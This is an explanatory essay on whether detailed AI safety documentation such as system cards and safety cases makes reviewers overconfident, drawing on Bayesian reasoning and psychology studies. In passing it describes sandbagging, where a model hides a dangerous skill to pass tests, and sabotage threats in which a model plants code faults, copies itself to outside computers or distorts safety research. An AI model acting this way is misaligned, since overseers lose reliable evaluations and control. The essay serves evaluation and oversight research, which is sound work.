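# Does detailed AI safety documentation make reviewers too confident?

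## What are these documents, and who relies on them?

AI safety documentation is a company's written account of what an AI model can do, how the company tested it, and why it considers the model safe enough to use. Companies that build the most capable models, known in the industry as frontier models, publish these documents when they release a new one. Customers, officials and researchers read them because little other information about the model is available in the first days after a release. Much of the same material also goes to the people inside the company who decide whether to release the model.

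These documents can correct a reviewer's judgement, but they can also make the reviewer too confident. A reviewer here is anyone who has to judge a document they didn't write. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want AI developers to write down more of their safety reasoning. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, they also note that critics in older industries accused safety cases, the most formal of these documents, of giving false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review well.

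### From model card to safety case

The model card began as a record of one to two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers include one with every machine-learning model they release. They were responding to failures that people discovered only after models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face, and she and others went on to show that such software made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. A card has nine sections, which include the model's intended use, the groups and conditions that might affect its accuracy, the test data, the scores for each group, and caveats. One of the paper's examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, and its scores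 show that a much larger share of the model's "smiling" verdicts are wrong for older men than for other groups. The developer writes the card to help other people decide whether to adopt the model for a particular purpose.

A model usually reaches the public inside a product, with an interface, filters, monitoring and links to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car, and credits Meta with formalizing the system card as a description of the whole system. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the term now means the long document that the company publishes with a model release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 covers capabilities, safeguards against misuse, honesty, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends),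 and the dangerous capabilities that Anthropic's policy requires it to test for. It also records the release decision and the reasons for it. Companies use these labels loosely. Google publishes "model cards" for its frontier model Gemini, Microsoft publishes "transparency notes", and Anthropic corrected a stray "model card" to "system card" in the Opus 4.6 document.

A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harm a model might do by covertly working against the people who use it, came about because a threshold in the company's rules for catastrophic risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, became hard to apply. A model crosses this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had planned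 to use for ruling this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Because it did not want its compliance to depend on such subjective judgements, Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to the standard its policy requires for models above the threshold. System cards now update the latest risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", and refers the reader to the company's August 2026 risk report for the reasons. These documents inform the decision about whether the risk remains acceptable with the safeguards in place.

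The safety case is the oldest and most demanding of these documents. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues trace it to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the company has to make the argument itself, and the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that rely on machine learning among the areas that have since adopted the method.

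A safety case must make a claim about an outcome, not just a process, because a developer could truthfully write "We ran the best available tests" about a dangerous model. The developer prepares the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead. Anthropic's policy calls for something similar once a model crosses the automated-researcher threshold. The company must then make an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

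### One claim, written two ways

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon. The evidence in its system card might be a table of results like this one, whose figures are invented.

| Test | With this model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to laboratory virology questions | 62% | 55% (human specialists) |
| Average score of production plans by volunteer biologists | 48 out of 100 | 41 out of 100 (web search only) |
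| Plans with an error that would stop production | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 (web search only) |
| Refusals of harmful biology requests | 99% | 98% (previous model) |

A reader cannot tell from the table whether the claim is true. The model outscores specialists on the questions and improves the volunteers' plans a little, but none of those plans would work. With only the table, the reader has to decide which of these facts matters.

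A safety case puts the decision on paper. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the usual three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, evidence is material that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. With the same invented results, the developer might write:

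- Claim: offered to the public through the developer's monitored online service, the model cannot enable a person with basic biology training to make a biological weapon which that person could not have made with a web search.
- Argument: making the weapon requires a working production plan. The volunteers had more training than the person in the claim, so if they could not write a working plan with the model's help, that person could not either. The high score on virology questions does not change this, because the specialists whom the developer consulted think that factual knowledge is not what holds such people back.
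- Evidence: the trial, with no working plan among twelve; the report of the consultation; and a forecast of how much better tools and prompting could make the model over the next year.

The reviewer can now challenge specific steps. Twelve plans, for instance, is a small sample. If 22 percent of plans written with the model's help would work, a trial of twelve would still find no working plans about one time in twenty. In their own sketch of such an "inability argument", Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. A trial of twelve cannot show that the risk is anywhere close to that low, so the developer would need further evidence, for example on how few people attempt such a thing. The argument no longer uses the refusal rate, which bears on whether the developer's safeguards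 hold rather than on what the model can do.

Anthropic's summary of its biology decision for Opus 4.6 falls between the two forms. The company reports that in an expert trial the model was slightly less helpful to participants than its predecessor and still made critical errors that left protocols unworkable. It concludes in one sentence that the model stays below the relevant threshold. It adds that it has "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about this, partly because it knows too little about who the attackers would be and which capabilities they would need.

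### What documentation is meant to achieve

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would let buyers compare models on more than a headline score, help regulators work out what to ask, and help people harmed by a model seek a remedy. They also expected cards to change how developers work, since reporting results for each group requires testing each group. Their second example was a classifier for abusive comments, whose first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users noticed the fault after release and the team later reduced it, but a card at launch might have revealed it sooner.

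Buhl and colleagues have broader hopes for safety cases. They reason that once the argument is explicit, a developer can find gaps in it and see how overall safety would change if one safeguard stopped working. Experts who disagree can find the step on which they differ, and executives who don't know the tests can learn why a given result matters. They also expect regulators to benefit, because a developer can adapt its argument to a new kind of system faster than an official can rewrite a rule.

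There is less evidence that the documents deliver these benefits. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. Users do seem to respond to documentation, but download counts can't show whether they chose well. On safety cases, Buhl and colleagues cite surveys of the field in which practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but the literature they cite contains little empirical evidence that it is. Good evidence is hard to get when the accidents in question are rare.

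Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They left the study of how different readers interpret cards for future work.

### The duty to publish

Developers first published these documents voluntarily, but legislators have begun to require them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for managing risk across all of a company's frontier models. It also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and developers may include that report in a system card. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical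 safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and publish a summary if managing the risk requires one. Anthropic lists both the California act and the EU code among the regimes its compliance framework serves.

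### How long the documents have become

The contents list of the Opus 4.6 card runs to page 212, a hundred times the length that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, is longer, and the last part of its appendix starts on page 316. The September card for the successor models is shorter, at about 210 pages. New cards also come out often. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, along with other models that year.

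Reading 316 pages at two minutes a page takes ten and a half hours. Checking a single conclusion can also mean moving between distant sections. In the Opus 4.6 card, the conclusion on biological weapons is on pages 14 and 15, and the biological test results are on pages 172 to 182. Many readers will stop at the summary, where an error can go uncorrected for a while. The executive summary of the June card gave alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low", and Anthropic corrected the summary sixteen days after release. Safety cases can grow long because a full one may analyse each component as well as the system.

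### Who reviews them

Internal approvers see the most information. For Opus 4.6, three Anthropic teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and summarized their findings in a report. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team then criticized that report, and both documents went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, who made the decision. These people can question the testers and, in principle, delay the release, but they also work to the release schedule. Anthropic discloses that its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, "under time pressure", and warns that teams in this position may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

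Outside evaluators get access to the model, but the company still runs most of the tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic let external testers examine versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and used their findings in the launch decision. Anything the testers find after launch comes too late to affect that decision. Auditors would have a different role under the scheme that Lee and colleagues propose. Accredited third parties would check that a submitted safety case is complete and its evidence authentic, and oversight bodies would then follow the system from version to version, without a launch deadline.

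Regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. The California, New York and EU rules require no such approval, so a developer can put a model on sale before any official has read about it. Regulators also tend to know less about a system than its developer does. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so Buhl and colleagues expect that inadequate ones will sometimes pass.

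Expert readers outside all these institutions see only the published version, and they work fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews frontier system cards at length in his newsletter, put the June card at 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. He told his readers that at some point one has to say "okay sure" and skip things, and that he would gloss over what had not changed much since earlier cards. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, and Mowshowitz published his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), two days later, again concentrating on what was new. He still rejected Anthropic's conclusion on one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but a reader who skims the familiar parts is trusting that somebody checked them properly the first time.

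## What does it mean for a reviewer to be too confident?

Here, a reviewer of a system card is too confident if they assign a higher probability to the model being safe than a careful reasoner with the same background knowledge would after weighing the evidence in the card and how the developer came to publish it. The difference between the two probabilities is the reviewer's unwarranted confidence. For example, if the reviewer is 95 percent sure that the model is safe and the careful reasoner would be 80 percent sure, then 15 percentage points of the reviewer's confidence are unwarranted.

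Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, is a related standard but easier to meet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If her forecasts of sun are right 19 times in 20, she can say she is 95 percent confident in such a forecast. But if four in five models are safe, a reviewer who reads nothing and answers "80 percent" every time is also perfectly calibrated.

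### How far a document should move its reader

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right size for the change. It is simplest in odds: the probability that the model is safe over the probability that it is not. An 80 percent chance of safety means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

> odds of safety after reading = odds of safety before reading × likelihood ratio

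The likelihood ratio is how much more probable this document is if the model is safe than if it is not:

> likelihood ratio = P(document | safe) ÷ P(document | not safe)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given that B is true. If the ratio is 10, the reader should multiply the odds by ten. If it is 1, the document was equally likely either way and should not change the reader's opinion.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A model without the capability passes a certain test with probability 0.95, and a model with it passes with probability 0.5, so a pass is 1.9 times as likely from a safe model. One pass raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 7.6:1 and lowers the chance of danger to 11.6 percent. If the developer reports ten passes and the reviewer treats them as independent, the reviewer multiplies the initial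 odds by 1.9 ten times, or by about 613. The odds of safety are then about 2,450:1, and the chance of danger is about 0.04 percent.

The rule does not take length into account, so three hundred pages are strong evidence only if a developer with a dangerous model would have been unlikely to produce them. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) therefore scores how well a company documents a claim separately from how much confidence the evidence deserves. A company can earn a good documentation score for clearly describing its threshold and decision process, and still get a "low" confidence label because most of the evidence is secret.

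### When the developer picks the results

Suppose that the developer in the example ran thirty tests instead of ten and published only ten that the model passed. A safe model would almost certainly pass at least ten of the thirty. A dangerous model, which passes about half its tests, would pass at least ten 98 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should fall only from 20 percent to 19.7 percent. But a reader who thinks the developer ran only those ten tests will estimate that chance at 0.04 percent, even though every published result is genuine.

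Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, call this reader's opinion the "naive belief", meaning what someone would conclude if they assumed the sender had disclosed every experiment. In their model, a sender commits publicly to one experiment, then can run more in private and disclose only the outcomes that help. Their motivating example is medicine, where drug companies register some trials in advance and can run others after approval. Merck, for example, delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

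How much a sender gains from this depends on what the reader believes after seeing the public result. In one of the paper's examples, the reader refuses the sender if the chance of a good state is below one third, gives it most of what it wants between one third and two thirds, and gives it everything above that. At 50 percent, the sender loses nothing by running a conclusive private experiment, because it can publish a good outcome and withhold a bad one. At 75 percent, it already has everything it wants and gains nothing from another experiment. By the same reasoning, a reviewer has more cause to suspect unpublished follow-up tests after a borderline result than after a convincing one.

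Readers could in theory counter selective disclosure by treating silence as bad news. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces this idea to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. If everyone knows that a developer has a result, readers will assume the worst when it isn't published. Any developer with a better result then gains by publishing it, which makes the results still unpublished look even worse, until hiding a result no longer helps anyone. Dye showed in 1985 that this argument fails when readers can't be sure the result exists, because a developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test.

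Gao extends the problem to large datasets, where a sender can drop unfavourable observations until the rest look like data from a better product. Readers can more easily verify that data are real than that they are complete. Dropping observations shrinks the dataset, but readers can detect this only if they know its original size. Sceptical readers therefore also discount results from honest senders who have little data.

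In practice, many readers are not sceptical enough about missing information. In a simple disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers underestimated how unfavourable the withheld information was.

An AI developer can report results selectively by choosing whether to present those for a model with or without its refusal training and other safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that results for only one of these versions can mislead, and find that companies rarely evaluate both. A low score with the safeguards on may mean that the model can't do the task or only that it declined, in which case someone who gets around the safeguards could still use it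 for the task.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. To make this harder, it proposes requiring a model's card, acceptable-use policy and licence to be consistent with each other. But a developer can leave a test with unfavourable results out of all three, so the paper's other suggestion, third-party audits, seems more useful.

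### When ten tests share one fault

Even if a developer publishes everything, passing ten tests may be little better evidence of a model's safety than passing one. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and several attempts. If a team uses the same weak elicitation in all ten tests, a model with a dangerous capability may still pass them all.

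Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a shared fault of this kind makes every model, safe or dangerous, pass every test. Otherwise the tests work as before and are independent. The probability of ten passes is then:

- for a safe model, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.719
- for a dangerous model, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.301

The likelihood ratio is 0.719 ÷ 0.301, or about 2.4, compared with 613 for the reader who assumed independence. The odds of safety rise from 4 to 1 to about 9.6 to 1, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of danger. A single pass would have left about 14 percent, so the other nine tests lowered the chance of danger by less than five percentage points.

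| Passes in a row | Chance of danger, independent tests | Chance of danger, 30% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 9.5% |
| 20 | less than 0.0001% | 12.0% |
| 50 | less than 0.0001% | 17.5% |

If the tests may share a fault, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous is lowest after six passes and then rises. Even a safe model fails a working test one time in twenty, so a long run of passes suggests that the tests are not working. After ten passes, the probability of a shared fault has risen from 30 percent to 47 percent. After enough passes, the reader should conclude that no model could have failed the tests and return to the original 20 percent estimate of danger.

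Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for witnesses at a police line-up. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Under that assumption, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 95 percent.

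The reader who assumed independence is 99.96 percent sure of safety when the evidence supports 90.5 percent. The gap is only nine percentage points, but this reader underestimates the probability of danger by a factor of about 230.

Further testing helps if the new test can fail for different reasons. An eleventh pass of the same kind would raise the chance of danger slightly, to 9.7 percent, but a pass on one equally accurate test that does not share the fault would lower it to 5.2 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) derive the general point from the laws of probability in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone, but likely if the claim is also true. Once a program has passed many tests, another pass is already likely, so they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of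 the code.

Reviewers rarely know how much two pieces of evidence overlap, and the overlap can greatly affect how much confidence they justify together. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider two lines of support that each give 49 percent confidence in a claim. Together they give 74 percent if they are independent, but they could give anywhere from 49 percent, if they overlap completely, to 98 percent, if they don't overlap at all.

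A longer argument can be weaker, because when a conclusion depends on every step, each added step adds doubt. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber misuse safety case that had only seven components, and they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component to reach 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment.

### Measures of how much the evidence adds

A reader can end up highly confident without having learned much, simply by starting out that way. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and examining safety cases, uses "confirmation measures" from philosophy to separate the reader's final confidence from the contribution of the evidence. For a claim C and evidence E, two of these measures are:

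> Keynes(C, E) = log ( P(C | E) ÷ P(C) )

> Good(C, E) = log ( P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C) )

Keynes's measure compares the probability of the claim after the evidence with its probability before. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. Both are zero when the evidence is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim.

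In the example, C is "the model is safe" and logarithms are to base 10. On Good's measure, ten passes score 2.79 if the tests are independent and 0.38 with the possible shared fault. On Keynes's measure, they score 0.10 and 0.05. Both of Keynes's scores are small because a claim that starts at 80 percent can gain at most 20 points, however strong the evidence. Good's measure has no such limit. To use it in this form, an assessor has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which is easy to forget when building a case for safety.

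Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with numbers they admit they "plucked from the air", in which programmers and testers work from the same specification. An error in the specification can then cause errors in both the software and the standard that the testers judge it by. Passing the tests raises the probability that the software is correct from 98.5 percent to 99.5 percent, so the final figure is high mainly because of the starting assumptions. Incorrect software would pass about a third of the time, which makes the likelihood ratio only about 3.

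Plausible evidence can even have no weight. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether an outcome is correct. The team has validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation record is equally likely whether or not the oracle can handle the new ones, so it is no evidence that the oracle can. A reviewer could ask whether a system card has the same problem if it relies on a test validated on an earlier model.

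*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) explains that Good's measure, as it stands, compares one hypothesis with its negation and can't handle several competing hypotheses. For an AI model, "not safe" covers several possibilities. The model might show a dangerous skill openly and fail the test, or it might have the same skill but deliberately underperform and pass. The reviewer has to decide how likely each possibility is before P(E | not C) has a value.

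Many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares likelihoods in words rather than numbers, partly because its pieces of evidence overlap. The 30 percent in the worked example is a guess too. But a reviewer who hasn't settled on a number can still ask whether ten tests share a fault, and in the example that question matters far more than the exact pass rates.

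### Honest authors and lucky reviewers

A reviewer can have unwarranted confidence even when the author is honest. A team that doesn't know its elicitation is weak can report ten passes in good faith. Rae and Alexander call safety work that gives unwarranted assurance "probative blindness", a term that also implies no intent to deceive. And a reviewer who sees through a dishonest document may have no unwarranted confidence in it.

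Selection bias can occur even when nobody chooses which evidence to include. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. The damaged planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

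A reviewer can also be too confident and still reach the right conclusion. In the shared-fault example, the model is safe about nine times in ten, so a reader who is 99.96 percent sure it is safe will usually be right. But a company that approves ten models on evidence like this should expect about one to be dangerous. A reviewer who has good reasons to be 90 percent confident will also be wrong one time in ten.

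The English mathematician Clifford drew this distinction in an 1877 essay. He imagined people who accuse others on poor evidence and later turn out to be right. He thought being right made them no less guilty, because what matters is whether they held the belief "on wrong grounds". In a passage that The Marginalian (2017) quotes, he also described a shipowner who stifles his doubts about his ship and sends it to sea, where it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had not sunk.

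Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* applies a similar case to safety work. Alice reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true by accident, and she should have looked for evidence that the clock was working. A reviewer who correctly concludes from ten passes that a model is safe is in the same position if the elicitation was too weak for any model to fail.

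### An experiment that would measure it

To find out whether documentation causes unwarranted confidence, researchers would need to hold the evidence fixed, vary its presentation and know whether each model is safe. They could train a large set of models, plant a dangerous capability in some, and run the same tests on all. For each model, they would write up the results as a bare table, a long system card and a safety case, with the same relevant facts in each. They would then randomly assign reviewers to versions and ask them, before and after reading, for the probability that the model is safe.

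Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in their final confidence has to come from the presentation. If readers of the long card are more confident than readers of the table, at least one group has misjudged the evidence. The comparison alone can't show which, because the table may have left its readers too doubtful. But the researchers know how many models have the capability and how often models with and without it pass the tests, including how often the tests fail together. From this they can calculate the probability that each set of results supports and subtract it from the reviewers' stated confidence.

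*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses a related score for people's confidence in their own probability estimates. It counts an estimate as accurate if it falls within three percentage points of the true value, then subtracts each subject's share of accurate estimates from the subject's average stated confidence. In the High Confidence treatment, confidence exceeded accuracy by about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. A score like this could show whether reviewers of safety documents know how rough their own estimates are.

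The set of models must include enough dangerous ones. If every model were safe, any style of writing that raised confidence would also appear to make reviewers more accurate. The strength of the evidence should vary too, because good documentation ought to raise confidence when the evidence is strong and lower it when the evidence is weak. A format that raises confidence equally in both cases doesn't help reviewers tell strong evidence from weak.

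The effect of length is hard to isolate because longer real system cards usually contain more evidence. The extra pages in the experiment would have to hold material that should not change a careful reader's estimate, such as general background or restated results. In practice, a thorough document may also indicate a thorough developer, which would justify some extra confidence. The researchers would have to remove that signal by writing every version themselves and telling the reviewers that they had.

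## Do readers grow more confident when a document says more?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether confidence and accuracy rise together as people get more information about the same question. Confidence usually rises faster. The questions are often about things like horse races and football games, because researchers can look up the right answer, which nobody can yet do for the safety of a frontier model. More recently, researchers have run similar tests with model cards and with explanations written by AI models. Extra detail often makes readers too confident, but some kinds of detail make them more careful.

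### More facts about the same question

In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, 32 people with varying experience in psychology judged the personality of a fairly normal person from a case file. The file came in four parts, each about a later period in the person's life. After each part, the participants answered 25 questions to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy hardly improved. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, cites the study and questions whether intelligence analysts go wrong mainly because they lack information.

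Experts on horse racing behaved in much the same way. Slovic's 1973 talk to finance researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a study of eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of races. Each handicapper chose the five facts he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40, from a list of 88 found on a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse will carry and the number of days since its last race. The researchers then gave the handicappers data on 40 past races, with the names removed. The handicappers ranked the top five horses in each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 of their chosen facts, and gave their confidence each time.

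On average, the eight handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. Three got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight grew more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with five facts, and they became overconfident only when they had more. In the text of his talk, which the blogger Big Al (2020) reposted in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic reports that when the handicappers judged races a second time, they departed from their earlier rankings more often if they had more facts.

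The handicappers chose the facts themselves, starting with those they valued most, so each new batch was, by their own judgment, less useful than the last. A reviewer who reads a system card's summary and then the next 200 pages may be in a similar position. If the summary already contains the most important results, the rest should usually change the reviewer's confidence only a little.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). College football experts predicted the winners of games from statistics such as average yards gained, without knowing which teams were playing. They started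 with six statistics for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30.

| Statistics per team | Correct predictions | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 68% | 5 points |
| 30 | 67% | 79% | 12 points |

The extra statistics may have helped a little, but confidence rose by eleven points and accuracy by only four.

Tsai and colleagues think people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes supporting research, including an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each factor. A statistical model fitted to an analyst's predictions described the analyst's method better than the analyst's own explanation. At least eight studies in various fields have used this approach, and the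 experts typically relied on a few factors but believed they had used many. One suggested reason is that people remember having looked at each factor, and don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at a time. Similarly, someone who has read a whole system card might remember the chapters on honesty, sabotage and cyberattacks without realizing that their verdict depends on two benchmark scores.

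Markman suggests another reason. Statistics never all favour the same team, so a person with 30 of them has more freedom to pick the ones that fit a conclusion they have already reached.

Extra information can make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes an experiment with real bets in which fans earned less money if they knew the names of the teams, yet still believed that the names improved their predictions. The name of the company on a system card could have a similar effect, since reviewers have opinions about AI companies much as fans do about teams.

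Other studies give a more favourable picture of people's confidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combines 36 studies of 1,485 mental health clinicians and finds a correlation of 0.15 between their confidence and accuracy. The correlation is weak, since confidence accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy, but it is stronger than researchers had assumed. How researchers ask about confidence may also matter. In an experiment published in 1986, people gave ranges that they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing some quantity. The ranges were too narrow, as in earlier studies, but people with more information gave wider ranges and made better predictions, so they were less overconfident. Reviewers might also use extra information better if they had to say how bad a model's risk could plausibly be, and not just whether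 it was acceptable.

The Center for the Study of Intelligence warns against taking the experiments at face value, because more data does improve some judgements. Analysts largely agree on what to check when judging whether an army division is ready for combat, so better data gives a better answer. A political forecast depends at least as much on the analyst's assumptions about how politics works as on the data, and more data may not correct those assumptions. System cards deal with both kinds of question. Readers can judge how often a model refuses harmful requests mostly from data, but their judgement of whether it might be hiding its aims depends heavily on their assumptions about how such a model would behave.

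### What readers miss when something is left out

The participants in these experiments became too confident about the information they were given. Readers of a safety document also have to account for what it leaves out, and they seem to be bad at that.

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the ways a system could fail into categories. In *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism, and one for all other problems. One group of participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group did the same with three of the branches removed.

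If people with the full tree assign 40 of the 100 cases to those three branches, people with the shorter tree should put about 40 extra cases under "all other problems", because cars still break down for the same reasons. In the experiment, both students and experienced mechanics added far too few.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by the missing branches, but still did not fully adjust for them.

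A safety case can have a similar gap. One about sabotage might cover the risks that the model plants faults in the company's code or copies itself to an outside computer, but omit the risk that it distorts the safety research it helps with. A reviewer could check the arguments about the first two risks carefully, correctly find them sound, and approve the case without asking about the third.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that dividing one branch into two made people think it was more important. A developer might therefore affect how serious a risk looks by choosing how many headings to give it. But adding detail to the branches had only small effects. This is some evidence that length doesn't explain everything, although the participants were estimating how common each fault was, not how sure they were of their estimates.

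### Longer explanations from AI models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, isolated the effect of length by asking AI models for longer or shorter explanations of the same answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment measured readers' confidence in the answers. The 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions, which were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. Each question came with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

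In the first experiment, 122 participants read the model's default explanations. They were generally overconfident about the multiple-choice answers and bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. To measure the latter, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50 percent. For comparison, the researchers did the same calculation with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which participants could not see.

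| Model | Participants' confidence | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM2 | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |

So the models had useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, and people reading the explanations mostly could not recover it.

In the second experiment, 179 participants saw answers with explanations of three lengths. The shortest was a bare statement, about nine words long, that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Short explanations added a sentence or so of reasons, and long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants were more confident after a short explanation than after a bare statement, and most confident after a long one. They did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements,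 and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference.

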